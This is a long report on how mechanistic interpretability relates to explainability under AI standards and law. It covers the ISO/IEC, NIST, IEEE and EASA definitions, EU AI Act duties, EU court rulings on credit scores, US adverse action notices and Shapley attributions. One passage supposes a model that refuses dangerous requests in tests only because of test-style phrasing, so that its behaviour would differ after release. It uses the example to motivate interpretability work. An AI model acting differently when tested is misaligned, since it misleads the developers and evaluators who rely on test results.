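# Mechanistic interpretability and explainability under AI standards: two aims, and when one can serve as evidence for the other

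## Background: opaque models and the people who want them explained

Mechanistic interpretability and explainability both concern explaining AI systems, and people often confuse them. Mechanistic interpretability is a research field that tries to recover the algorithm a trained neural network carries out from the numbers inside it. In technical standards and laws, explainability is a property a system has when a given audience can understand the reasons for its behaviour, or the main factors behind it. Both are relevant whenever someone has to show an auditor, a regulator or the public that a system is fit for use, and has to decide what counts as having explained it.

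### Why a trained network is hard to explain

Programmers write most software as rules. A bank's lending program might contain a line that refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40 per cent of their income, and the bank could, in principle, show that line to a refused applicant who asks why. A neural network instead calculates its output through a long chain of arithmetic, using numbers set by training on examples, and contains no such line.

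Those numbers are the weights. The smallest working part of a network, a unit, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. In a common design, the unit outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output is its activation. For example, a unit might receive three facts about a loan applicant, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1: income 0.6, debt 0.8 and years at the current address 0.2. With weights of 1.5, −2 and 0.5, the total is 0.9 − 1.6 + 0.1 = −0.6, so the activation is 0. If the debt were 0.3 instead, the total would be 0.9 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.4, and so would the activation.

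A person can see at a glance that income raises that unit's total and that debt lowers it more strongly. Units become harder to read when designers stack them in layers, so that the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. A unit in the second layer receives only mixtures of income and debt. Ten layers later, the inputs are mixtures of earlier mixtures, and nobody decided what any of them should represent.

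Language models, the networks behind chatbots, also have attention heads. These models process text as a sequence of positions, roughly one per word, and attention heads carry information between positions. For each position, a head computes how strongly to draw on each earlier one, then brings in information in those proportions. In the sentence "Anna gave Tom the keys because she was leaving", a head might carry something about "Anna" to the position of "she". GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each, and about 124 million weights, far fewer than today's leading models.

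Training sets all these weights. It runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The EU AI Act's definition of training data, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, likewise describes training as fitting a system's "learnable parameters", which in a network are chiefly its weights. Developers choose the data, the size of the network and the measure of error, but not the weights themselves. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, describe generative AI systems as having properties that come from "complex interactions rather than explicit programming", and count this among the reasons legal compliance is hard to verify.

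A model can be opaque because it is kept secret or because it is hard to understand. A loan applicant cannot look inside the bank's model because the bank, or the firm that supplied it, keeps it private. The firm that trained the model can print every weight and record every activation, but may still be unable to say why the model gave the answer it did. If the applicant were given the weights, she still would not know why the model gave its answer.

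This difficulty also arises outside neural networks. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a payment-fraud detector made of 250 decision trees, each a series of at most six yes-or-no questions about a transaction. A single tree is easy to follow, but it can have up to 64 endpoints. The 250 trees together can have up to 16,000, and the fraud score adds up the values of one endpoint from every tree. A bank may owe people explanations of a system like this too, though mechanistic interpretability has little to do with it.

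### Standards and the bodies that check against them

A technical standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. The definition published by HZN, the Croatian standards body, also requires that the drafters reach consensus and that a recognised body approve the document. A note adds that standards should rest on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". AI does not easily meet this condition. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, list random behaviour, dependence on data and immature evaluation methods among the reasons AI is hard to standardise.

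Several bodies write standards or similar guidance for AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint international standards, including ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, also runs a standards programme. In Europe, the main drafters are CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI, JTC 21, was set up in June 2021. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, reports 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development.

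Companies can usually ignore a standard, but EU law gives them a legal benefit for complying with a harmonised one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards describes the process. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard that turns given legal requirements into technical specifications. Experts draft it, and if the Commission finds that it satisfies the law, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system which complies with the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, and anyone who disagrees has to prove otherwise.

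The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, logging, accuracy, human oversight, and transparency and information for users. Explainability is not one of the ten, so any requirement for it has to appear under another heading.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to arrive. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates its start as a harmonised standard to 14 October 2026. The Commission had wanted a new text because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a notice of 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman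 Teresa Anjinho pressed the Commission to make the drafting process more open.

Checking a system against the requirements is called conformity assessment. Often the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, does this itself. For some systems, EU law requires a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to carry out such assessments. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out which procedure applies to which use. Providers of biometric systems may need a notified body, depending on whether they have fully applied harmonised standards. AI inside products such as medical devices follows the procedure for that product. For the other uses in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk applications, the provider assesses its own system under a procedure called internal control.

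Annex III includes systems that judge whether a person is creditworthy, so a bank's loan-scoring model can satisfy the Act without any notified body having looked at it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of the duties on such systems to 2 December 2027, mainly because standards and national authorities were not ready.

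When a notified body takes part under the Act's own procedure, it examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation and issues a certificate that these met the requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 44* page, certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for AI in regulated products, and the body can suspend or withdraw one sooner if the system stops complying. Private certification firms also issue voluntary certificates against standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which attest to an organisation's management. How much weight an outside assessment deserves is disputed. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work at Germany's accreditation body, note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that scholars have criticised the reliance on private assessors who have contracts with the providers they assess.

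Two other forms of checking apply well beyond EU product law. One is an audit, in which the developer or an outsider examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writer breaks one large claim, such as "this model is safe to release to the public", into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

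### Who asks for an explanation, and what for

The European Commission's *Article 86* page describes a right to explanation that can apply to a refused loan applicant. The right covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems. If such a decision significantly affects her, and she considers the effect on her health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse, she can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The duty to explain falls on the deployer, here the bank, which may have bought the model from another firm and never had access to its weights. According to *GFGE* (2026), an affected person may ask why an outcome occurred or what could change it. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) adds that the explanation has to be accessible enough for her to seek recourse.

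The bank's staff work under different pressures. The fraud detector in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* scores about 4.2 million transactions a day, of which about 0.08 per cent are fraudulent. It catches 83 per cent of the fraud, and 71 per cent of what it flags is fraud. If those rates hold on live traffic, it flags roughly 1,100 legitimate payments every day. Analysts can override a block, and to do that quickly and correctly they need to know which facts about the transaction drove the score. The system has 200 milliseconds to produce both the score and the explanation, which leaves no time for further study. Compliance officers at the same bank want a tamper-evident log from which they can reconstruct a decision months later.

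*Beyond Technocratic XAI* counts auditors among the "validators", who assess fairness, risk or adherence to norms and need structured explanations that match regulatory standards. For regulators, *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, recommends logs of inputs and evidence that decisions met legal standards, and warns that fluent prose is inadequate for this purpose. The AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for AI, can order companies under the Digital Omnibus to explain the AI systems it oversees and give it access to them. It can appoint outside auditors to help, and a company that supplies misleading information risks a fine.

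The last of these people is the developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, who has to decide whether to release it. The harmonised standards now in preparation are for high-risk systems. For general-purpose models the EU has a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity, so the developer can't settle the decision by complying with a standard. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* holds that developers need explanations with technical faithfulness, meaning that the explanation matches what the model actually computes, regardless of how convincing it sounds.

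Suppose a developer is deciding whether to release a model that has refused every dangerous request in testing. The model may have refused because the requests were dangerous, or because they contained phrasing that is common in tests but rare among real users. The test results would be the same either way, and the difference would appear only after release. If the developer could find the internal process behind the refusals, they could tell beforehand which explanation was right.

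These audiences overlap. A bank's compliance officer, for example, is part staff and part auditor. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* has four groups, while *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) adopts a scheme with five. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews by Hoffman and colleagues that cast doubt on the assumption that the groups are clearly distinct. The groups' needs still conflict. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) observes that the formality regulators and auditors expect can work against the simplicity that end-users want.

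The applicant and the developer need the most different explanations, and this report returns to both throughout. A good answer for the applicant might be a one-page letter saying that a model scored her application, a loan officer confirmed the refusal, and the main elements were her existing debts and two late payments. She could then contest the late payments or pay down the debt. A good answer for the developer might be a hundred-page study of which parts of the network make the model refuse requests, including experiments in which researchers switched those parts off and recorded what changed. A letter like the applicant's would not help the developer predict how a model behaves on requests nobody has tried, and a similar study of the bank's model would not show the applicant whether a person had reviewed her case.

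Both asked for "an explanation". Could one document satisfy both? If not, could the developer's kind of document still count as evidence when a company has to show that its system meets a standard, passes an audit or is safe to release?

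## How standards and laws define explainability

Whether one document could satisfy both the loan applicant and the developer depends on what counts as an explanation. Standards bodies have published several definitions of explainability, which differ on what must be explained, who must understand it, and whether the explanation must accurately describe the process inside the model. If a definition does not require this accuracy, studying the model's internals does not help a company meet it.

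### From factors to reasons

ISO/IEC 22989:2022, the joint AI vocabulary of ISO and the IEC, treats explainability as a property of an AI system, namely the ability to express "important factors influencing the AI system results in a way that humans can understand". A note to the definition says that explainability is meant to answer the question "Why?" without arguing that the chosen course was the best one. The bank's letter to the refused loan applicant fits this definition well if her debts and late payments did influence the score, and the bank does not have to show that refusing her was wise.

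TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), a technical specification on explainability and interpretability published that September, uses the same definition of a stakeholder as the 2022 vocabulary but gives a new one for explainability. Under the new definition, a system is explainable if it "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour".

The new definition replaces factors with reasons. A factor is something that affected the result, such as a debt of €30,000. A reason, in ordinary use, also connects the factor to the outcome. For example, a debt of €30,000 would leave the applicant with too little income to make the repayments. An applicant given only a list of factors has to make that connection herself.

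The change of audience probably matters more. Under the 2022 definition, an explanation has to work for "humans", without specifying which ones. Under the 2025 definition, a system is explainable to a particular audience. A bank's fraud detector might be explainable to its analysts, who know the bank's codes for types of merchant, but not to the customer whose payment it blocked. Similarly, a hundred-page study of a network's internals could make a model explainable to a team of interpretability researchers, even if most people could not follow it.

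Two smaller changes have a similar effect. "Results" became "behaviour", which suits a developer who wants to understand a pattern of refusals across thousands of requests. "Express" became "enables", so the system need not produce the explanation itself. A note to the definition confirms that methods count if they let people reach their own interpretation.

In the draft of TS 6254 dated 3 March (ISO/IEC, 2025), a reason can be either a rationale or a justification. A rationale identifies causes that affected the system when it made a decision. A justification is information sufficient to pick the decision from the possible outcomes, "without assumption on the set of causes that have affected the decision process". The definition of explainability did not change between this draft and publication, but the definitions of some supporting terms may have.

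Suppose the bank's model lowered the applicant's score because of her postcode, without using her debts at all. Her debts might still be heavy enough to warrant a refusal. A letter citing them would then give a justification in the draft's sense, and an applicant who understood it would have comprehended a reason for the system's behaviour. The letter would describe her finances correctly but mislead her about how the model had scored her.

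The draft does include a measure of how well explanations match the system, called behavioural accuracy. It compares the outcomes an explanation leads to with the decisions the system made. Because it compares only outputs, it can miss the problem with the letter. If people in the marked-down postcodes usually have heavy debts, an explanation based on debt will predict most of the model's refusals.

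The draft reserves "intrinsic interpretability" for models whose structure or content holds their criteria and decision process in an intelligible way. According to a note, millions of parameters do not usually meet that condition, so access to a model's internals is not enough to make it interpretable in this sense.

### What TS 6254 contains

ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes approaches to explainability and gives guidance on where they apply. According to its introduction, ISO/IEC wrote it to help people comply with regulatory requirements, whether these are called explainability, interpretability or something else. The specification uses "explainability" for all of them. A company can use it to choose a method, but whether that method is good enough depends on the law or contract that requires the explanation.

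A chapter on the objectives of different stakeholders follows the definitions and a short overview. The contents list has separate entries for users, developers, product or service providers, platform providers, system integrators, data providers, evaluators, auditors and "AI subjects", a category that seems to include the loan applicant. Regulators and policy makers appear under "relevant authorities".

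The next chapter covers eight stages of a system's life, from inception to retirement. For three of them (design and development, verification and validation, and deployment), it has separate headings for work on the "explainability component" and for explainability's contribution to the stage. In verification, for example, it separates evaluating the explainability component from using explainability to help evaluate the system. A company could do just one of these, such as checking that customers understand its refusal letters, or using explanations to find out whether the model relies on postcodes.

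A taxonomy then sorts methods by the need they serve, the form of the explanation, the technical approach and the technical constraints. The headings on needs include audience expertise, completeness and depth. Forms range from numbers and pictures to interactive tools. About 25 pages on individual methods follow, covering empirical analysis, post hoc methods applied to a finished model, inherently interpretable components, and systems designed to produce explanations as they work. Attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to an output, is a familiar post hoc method.

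No heading includes mechanistic interpretability or circuits. Ablation, which means removing part of a system and measuring what changes, appears under empirical analysis. Researchers who study a network's internals also use ablation, so the taxonomy includes at least one of their methods. The three annexes are informative, meaning they set no requirements.

### Other definitions in use

ISO and the IEC had used the words differently in ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 technical report on testing AI-based systems. The report defines explainability as the level of understanding of how a system came up with a given result, and interpretability as the level of understanding of how the underlying AI technology works. Both are matters of degree, and neither definition specifies an audience. A tester could understand how neural networks work in general, which counts as some interpretability under this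 definition, without knowing why a particular network refused a loan.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, from January 2023, defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in the context of the purposes its designers gave it. NIST associates explainability with how a system made a decision, and interpretability with why. ISO/IEC 22989, by contrast, associates explainability with why.

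NIST's definition of explainability sounds closest to mechanistic interpretability because it refers to mechanisms, but a much less detailed account can satisfy it. The framework recommends addressing poor explainability by describing how the system functions, in terms adapted to the user's role, knowledge and skill. A diagram of a loan model's main stages might be enough for a branch manager. The developer's study of refusals would count as work on explainability under NIST's definition, but would fit more naturally under interpretability in TR 29119-11. Two companies could therefore report on their models' "interpretability" and be describing different things.

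Phillips, Hahn and colleagues had dealt with truth more directly in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a NIST report also known as IR 8312. Their principles are:

- Explanation: the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs, its processes or both.
- Meaningful: the intended consumers can understand the explanations.
- Explanation accuracy: an explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output", accurately reflects the system's process, or does both.
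- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

A loan refusal letter that cites the applicant's debts when the model used her postcode is meaningful but inaccurate. Phillips and colleagues also distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. A model can refuse a reliable borrower with an accurate explanation, or an unreliable one with a false explanation. The distinction is useful to auditors because testing how often the model predicts default correctly would not detect false explanations. In 2021, researchers were still developing ways to measure explanation accuracy, and the Phillips report set no threshold for it.

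IEEE standard 7001-2021, on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets checkable levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings. For users, level 1 requires documentation. At level 3, a user can ask the system why it just did something, and at level 4, what it would do in a given situation. The standard defines explainability as the extent to which stakeholders can readily understand the information they receive.

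IEEE 7001 also requires that the information be honest and relevant to the causes of the system's action. For a neural network, honesty is a weaker condition than accuracy, because engineers can honestly say that their model relies on debt and be mistaken.

### Two kinds of explainability in aviation

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper describes explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, at the right level of detail and at the right time. It distinguishes two kinds of explainability by audience. "Development and post-operations" explainability serves the engineers who build a system, the authorities that certify it and the investigators who examine it after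 an accident. "Operational" explainability serves pilots, air traffic controllers and other end users.

EASA addresses explanations for certifiers in its guidance on AI assurance and explanations for pilots in its guidance on human factors. For a camera system that finds the runway during landing, a certifier might want to know whether the network recognises the runway's edges and markings or the mown grass that surrounded every runway in its training images. The pilot has a few seconds and mainly needs to see where the system has placed the runway and whether to trust it. Evidence about the network's internals could therefore matter to the certifier even if no pilot ever saw it.

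The concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first formal regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07. Under the AI Act, the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules, but the Act's transparency articles do not apply directly to aircraft. The European Parliament and Council made a technical correction in the Digital Omnibus so that the Commission's duty covers the high-risk requirements in full.

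### The definitions compared

| Definition | What needs explaining | To whom | Must it be true of the inner process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989:2022, explainability | Important factors influencing results | Humans in general | The factors must have influenced the result |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, explainability | Reasons for the system's behaviour | A given human audience | No such condition in the definition; in the March 2025 draft, a justification need not be |
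| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11:2020, explainability | How the system came up with a given result | Not specified | Implied |
| ISO/IEC TR 29119-11:2020, interpretability | How the underlying AI technology works | Not specified | Implied for the technology, not for a particular decision |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, explainability | Mechanisms underlying the system's operation | Operators, overseers and users | Implied, at whatever level of detail suits the reader |
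| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, interpretability | Meaning of the output, given the system's purpose | Operators, overseers and users | No |
| NIST IR 8312, four principles | Outputs, processes or both | Intended consumers | Yes, for the reason behind the output or for the process |
| IEEE 7001-2021, transparency and explainability | Causes of an action, decision or behaviour | Five groups, each with its own levels | The information must be honest and relevant to the causes |
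| EASA, development and post-operations | How the application produces its results | Developers, certifiers and investigators | The information must be reliable |
| EASA, operational | How the application produces its results | Pilots, controllers and other end users | The information must be reliable |

Only NIST IR 8312 makes accuracy a separate principle, and it requires a correct statement of the reason for an output, not an account of the steps that led to it. None of the definitions calls for white-box evidence, which requires access to a model's weights or internal activity. A company may use such evidence to check whether its explanation is accurate, but it can satisfy most of these definitions without it.

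### The duties in the AI Act

The AI Act has no definition of explainability. It divides the subject among several provisions, each meant for a different reader.

Article 13 sets out a provider's duties to a deployer, such as the bank that buys a credit model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page, providers must make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Where applicable, the instructions for use must describe the system's technical capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining its output, and include information that helps the deployer interpret that output. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, lists explainability techniques as a way to supply such information. But because these requirements apply only "where applicable", a provider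 could argue that its system has no such technical capabilities to describe.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust a machine too much, and override the output or stop the system. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, using the interpretation tools available. For the bank's loan officer, that might mean seeing that the score fell because of two late payments, and knowing that the model's scores are often wrong for people who have recently moved to the country.

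Auditors and authorities get their information from the technical documentation, whose minimum contents are listed in Annex IV. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) identifies two items that might include findings from mechanistic interpretability. The provider must describe the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms (point 2(b)) and assess which technical measures would help people interpret the outputs (point 2(e)).

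Neither item clearly requires recovering the algorithm a network has learned. A provider could describe the general logic of a credit model by writing that a neural network turns 40 facts about an applicant into an estimated probability of default, and that training adjusted its weights to reduce errors on past loans. This description would be true but would reveal nothing about what the weights compute. The requirement could change without new legislation from Parliament and the Council. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the Commission can amend Annex IV where technical progress makes that necessary for assessing compliance.

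Article 86 gives the refused applicant a right to an explanation from the bank. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues that the explanation has to be good enough for people to challenge the decision. On that reading, the letter citing her debts would be inadequate if the model had used her postcode, because she would challenge the wrong thing. Article 86 requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful" but does not separately require them to be accurate.

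A conformity assessment does not cover this right. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, reproduces the definition of conformity assessment, which is limited to the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III. That section includes Articles 11, 13 and 14, but Article 86 is among the remedies in Chapter IX. A credit model can therefore pass its conformity assessment even if no one has checked whether the bank can explain a refusal to the applicant.

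### What the 2026 amendments changed

When the European Parliament and Council passed the Digital Omnibus in July 2026, they moved the dates but did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 86 or of the two Annex IV items.

| Provision | Who owes it | Who benefits | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
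| Article 14 | Provider | People overseeing the system | The same dates as Article 13 |
| Annex IV, points 2(b) and 2(e), through Article 11 | Provider | National authorities and notified bodies | The same dates as Article 13 |
| Article 86 | Deployer | Person affected by the decision | 2 August 2026, for most Annex III uses |

Article 86 kept the Act's general starting date because the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The right to an explanation applies to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but the article that classifies those systems as high-risk is in Section 1, which does not apply until December 2027. The new dates therefore leave it unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. A bank could argue that it has no "high-risk" system yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers could easily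 have postponed the right if they had wanted to.

Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if the design later changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully sold before that date, every later unit of the same type and model is also exempt, as long as the design stays the same. Read literally, this also exempts a bank with an unchanged model from Article 86, since the exemption refers to the whole regulation and deployers count as operators. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

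The Omnibus also lets small and medium-sized firms, and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps", supply the elements of Annex IV on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The Commission can limit how Articles 13 and 14 apply to AI in certain regulated products where the law on those products already gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

A change to Article 25, by contrast, requires firms that supply a model or component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with its provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. Without such an agreement, a company that builds a credit tool on another firm's language model could hardly describe the tool's general logic, let alone study the model's internals.

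### The Court of Justice on automated credit scores

A refused applicant may already have a right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. People subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted that phrase for credit scores in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025.

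The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had found that she was not creditworthy enough, and she wanted to know how the company had reached that result. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation had to be concise, intelligible and easy to access.

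The Court suggested that the company might tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, it reasoned, because neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much she may see.

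This ruling comes closer to requiring a true explanation than anything in Articles 13, 14 or 86. The words "actually applied" would rule out a letter that cites debts when the score depended on a postcode, even if the debts could have justified a refusal. The Court also held that a complete explanation is not enough if it is unclear, so a bank could not meet its duty by sending the applicant a study of its model's circuits. The bank might still find such a study useful, since it has to know which principles its model applied before it can explain them in a page.

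Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation only to the extent that EU law, such as the GDPR, does not already provide it, according to the European Commission's page on the article. An applicant relies on the GDPR if a computer refuses the loan by itself, but may be able to use Article 86 if a loan officer makes the final decision. The GDPR may also apply in some cases where a loan officer decides, because the Court held in *SCHUFA* in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it.

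### The European standard is still a draft

A harmonised standard could spell out what Articles 13 and 14 require in practice. The draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timetable briefing that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. All the harmonised standards except the one on quality management were still in development in October 2026, so no company can yet gain a presumption of conformity with Articles 13 and 14 by following a standard.

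Practitioners have complained about the lack of detail. *From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025) reports interviews with eight specialists in law, compliance and AI, held between December 2024 and March 2025. The interviewees wanted clearer guidance on what counts as compliance, and some expected companies to adopt superficial explanations just to satisfy the rules. Two said the field had no agreed definition of explainability. The sample was small and self-selected (eight of the 50 people approached). The interviews also took place before TS 6254 came out, but TS 6254 is not a harmonised standard under the Act, so following it gives a company no presumption of conformity.

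The Commission also has to issue guidelines on how Articles 8 to 15 apply. Until the guidelines and the standard are available, providers preparing for December 2027 have to argue from the articles themselves. A provider whose explanations are easy to understand would still have to decide how to show that a loan officer relying on them interprets the output "correctly", as Article 14 requires.

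## Explaining a decision by its influential factors

Companies usually explain an automated decision by naming the inputs that influenced it most. American lenders did this for decades with scorecards, which add up points for factors such as income and past debts, so anyone with the card can see where an applicant lost points. Neural networks have no such card, so companies that use them generally turn to attribution, which typically estimates each input's influence by altering the inputs and comparing the outputs.

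### The reasons American lenders must give

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses a completed application has 30 days to notify the applicant. According to *§ 1002.9 Notifications* in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s Regulation B, this adverse action notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. A lender can't simply write that she failed to reach its qualifying score.

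The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even one that would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of her car. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that hers was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but states that more than four are unlikely to help. The American rule therefore requires factors, as the 2022 ISO/IEC definition of explainability does, and also requires that they be the true ones.

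Many lenders combine a model with a human decision. If the model passes an applicant but a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons given for the refusal must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the model scored the same facts. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders that use a credit score to disclose it, along with up to four key factors that lowered it (five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries). Copying those factors into the notice does not meet the duty to explain the refusal itself.

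*Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (Collazo, 2021) quotes legislative history that gives two purposes for these notices. Lenders who know they must explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate, and rejected applicants would learn where their credit fell short. A clear but false explanation could defeat both purposes.

In 2022 the CFPB applied the rule directly to AI. A circular told lenders not to use complex algorithms if doing so left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. The agency withdrew that circular, and a 2023 one on its sample notice forms, on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. It said the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by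 the CFPB*. The law itself did not change, as Diane Thompson of the National Consumer Law Center said in an NCLC notice, and the Act and Regulation B still require lenders to give applicants specific and accurate reasons.

The CFPB amended other parts of Regulation B in 2026 but left the commentary on reasons unchanged. The amendments took effect on 21 July, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, and two organisations sued over them in October. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Rouzer (2026) says the amendments eliminate or narrow three protections against discrimination.

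Colorado will add its own duties on 1 January 2027. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires a company whose automated system materially influences a decision against a consumer to send the consumer, within 30 days, a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it. The consumer can ask for a human review where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, but the company does not have to disclose the model's weights. A federal notice is enough if it covers everything Colorado requires. The new rules cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

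### From scorecards to Shapley values

Regulation B leaves the method of choosing reasons to the lender. The commentary describes two acceptable methods, both of which compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. One uses the average among applicants who only just passed, and the other the average among all applicants. Suppose an applicant failed on this scorecard:

| Factor | Her points | Average, those who just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
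|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 10 | 50 | 40 | 52 | 42 |
| Income | 30 | 45 | 15 | 75 | 45 |
| Years at address | 15 | 20 | 5 | 22 | 7 |

Her main problem is missed payments by the first method and income by the second. Both answers are correct because the first method compares her with people who barely got a loan, while the second compares her with everyone who applied.

The commentary also accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to one of these. That test is hard to apply to a neural network, which does not assign separate points to each factor. The effect of a missed payment may depend on income, and the effect of income may depend on the size of the loan. Lenders therefore need another way to divide the score among the inputs, and a popular one comes from game theory.

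In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to share the winnings of a team among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is playing. Lundberg and Lee adapted his solution to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. The inputs are the players, and the model's output is what they share. Let N be the set of all n inputs. For any subset S, let v(S) be the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do among other applicants. The Shapley value of input i is

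φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The second bracket is the change in the average output when input i joins the subset. The first is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that an input makes, over every order in which someone could reveal the inputs one by one.

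Suppose a loan model has two inputs, income and missed payments. Its predicted risk of default is 0.30 with neither known, 0.35 with only the applicant's income known, 0.50 with only her missed payments known, and 0.60 with both. Two inputs can come in two orders:

| Order | Change from income | Change from missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05 | 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25 |
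| Missed payments first | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.075 | 0.225 |

The two attributions add up to 0.30, the gap between the applicant's risk of 0.60 and the starting figure of 0.30. Missed payments account for three quarters of that gap, so the lender would list them first.

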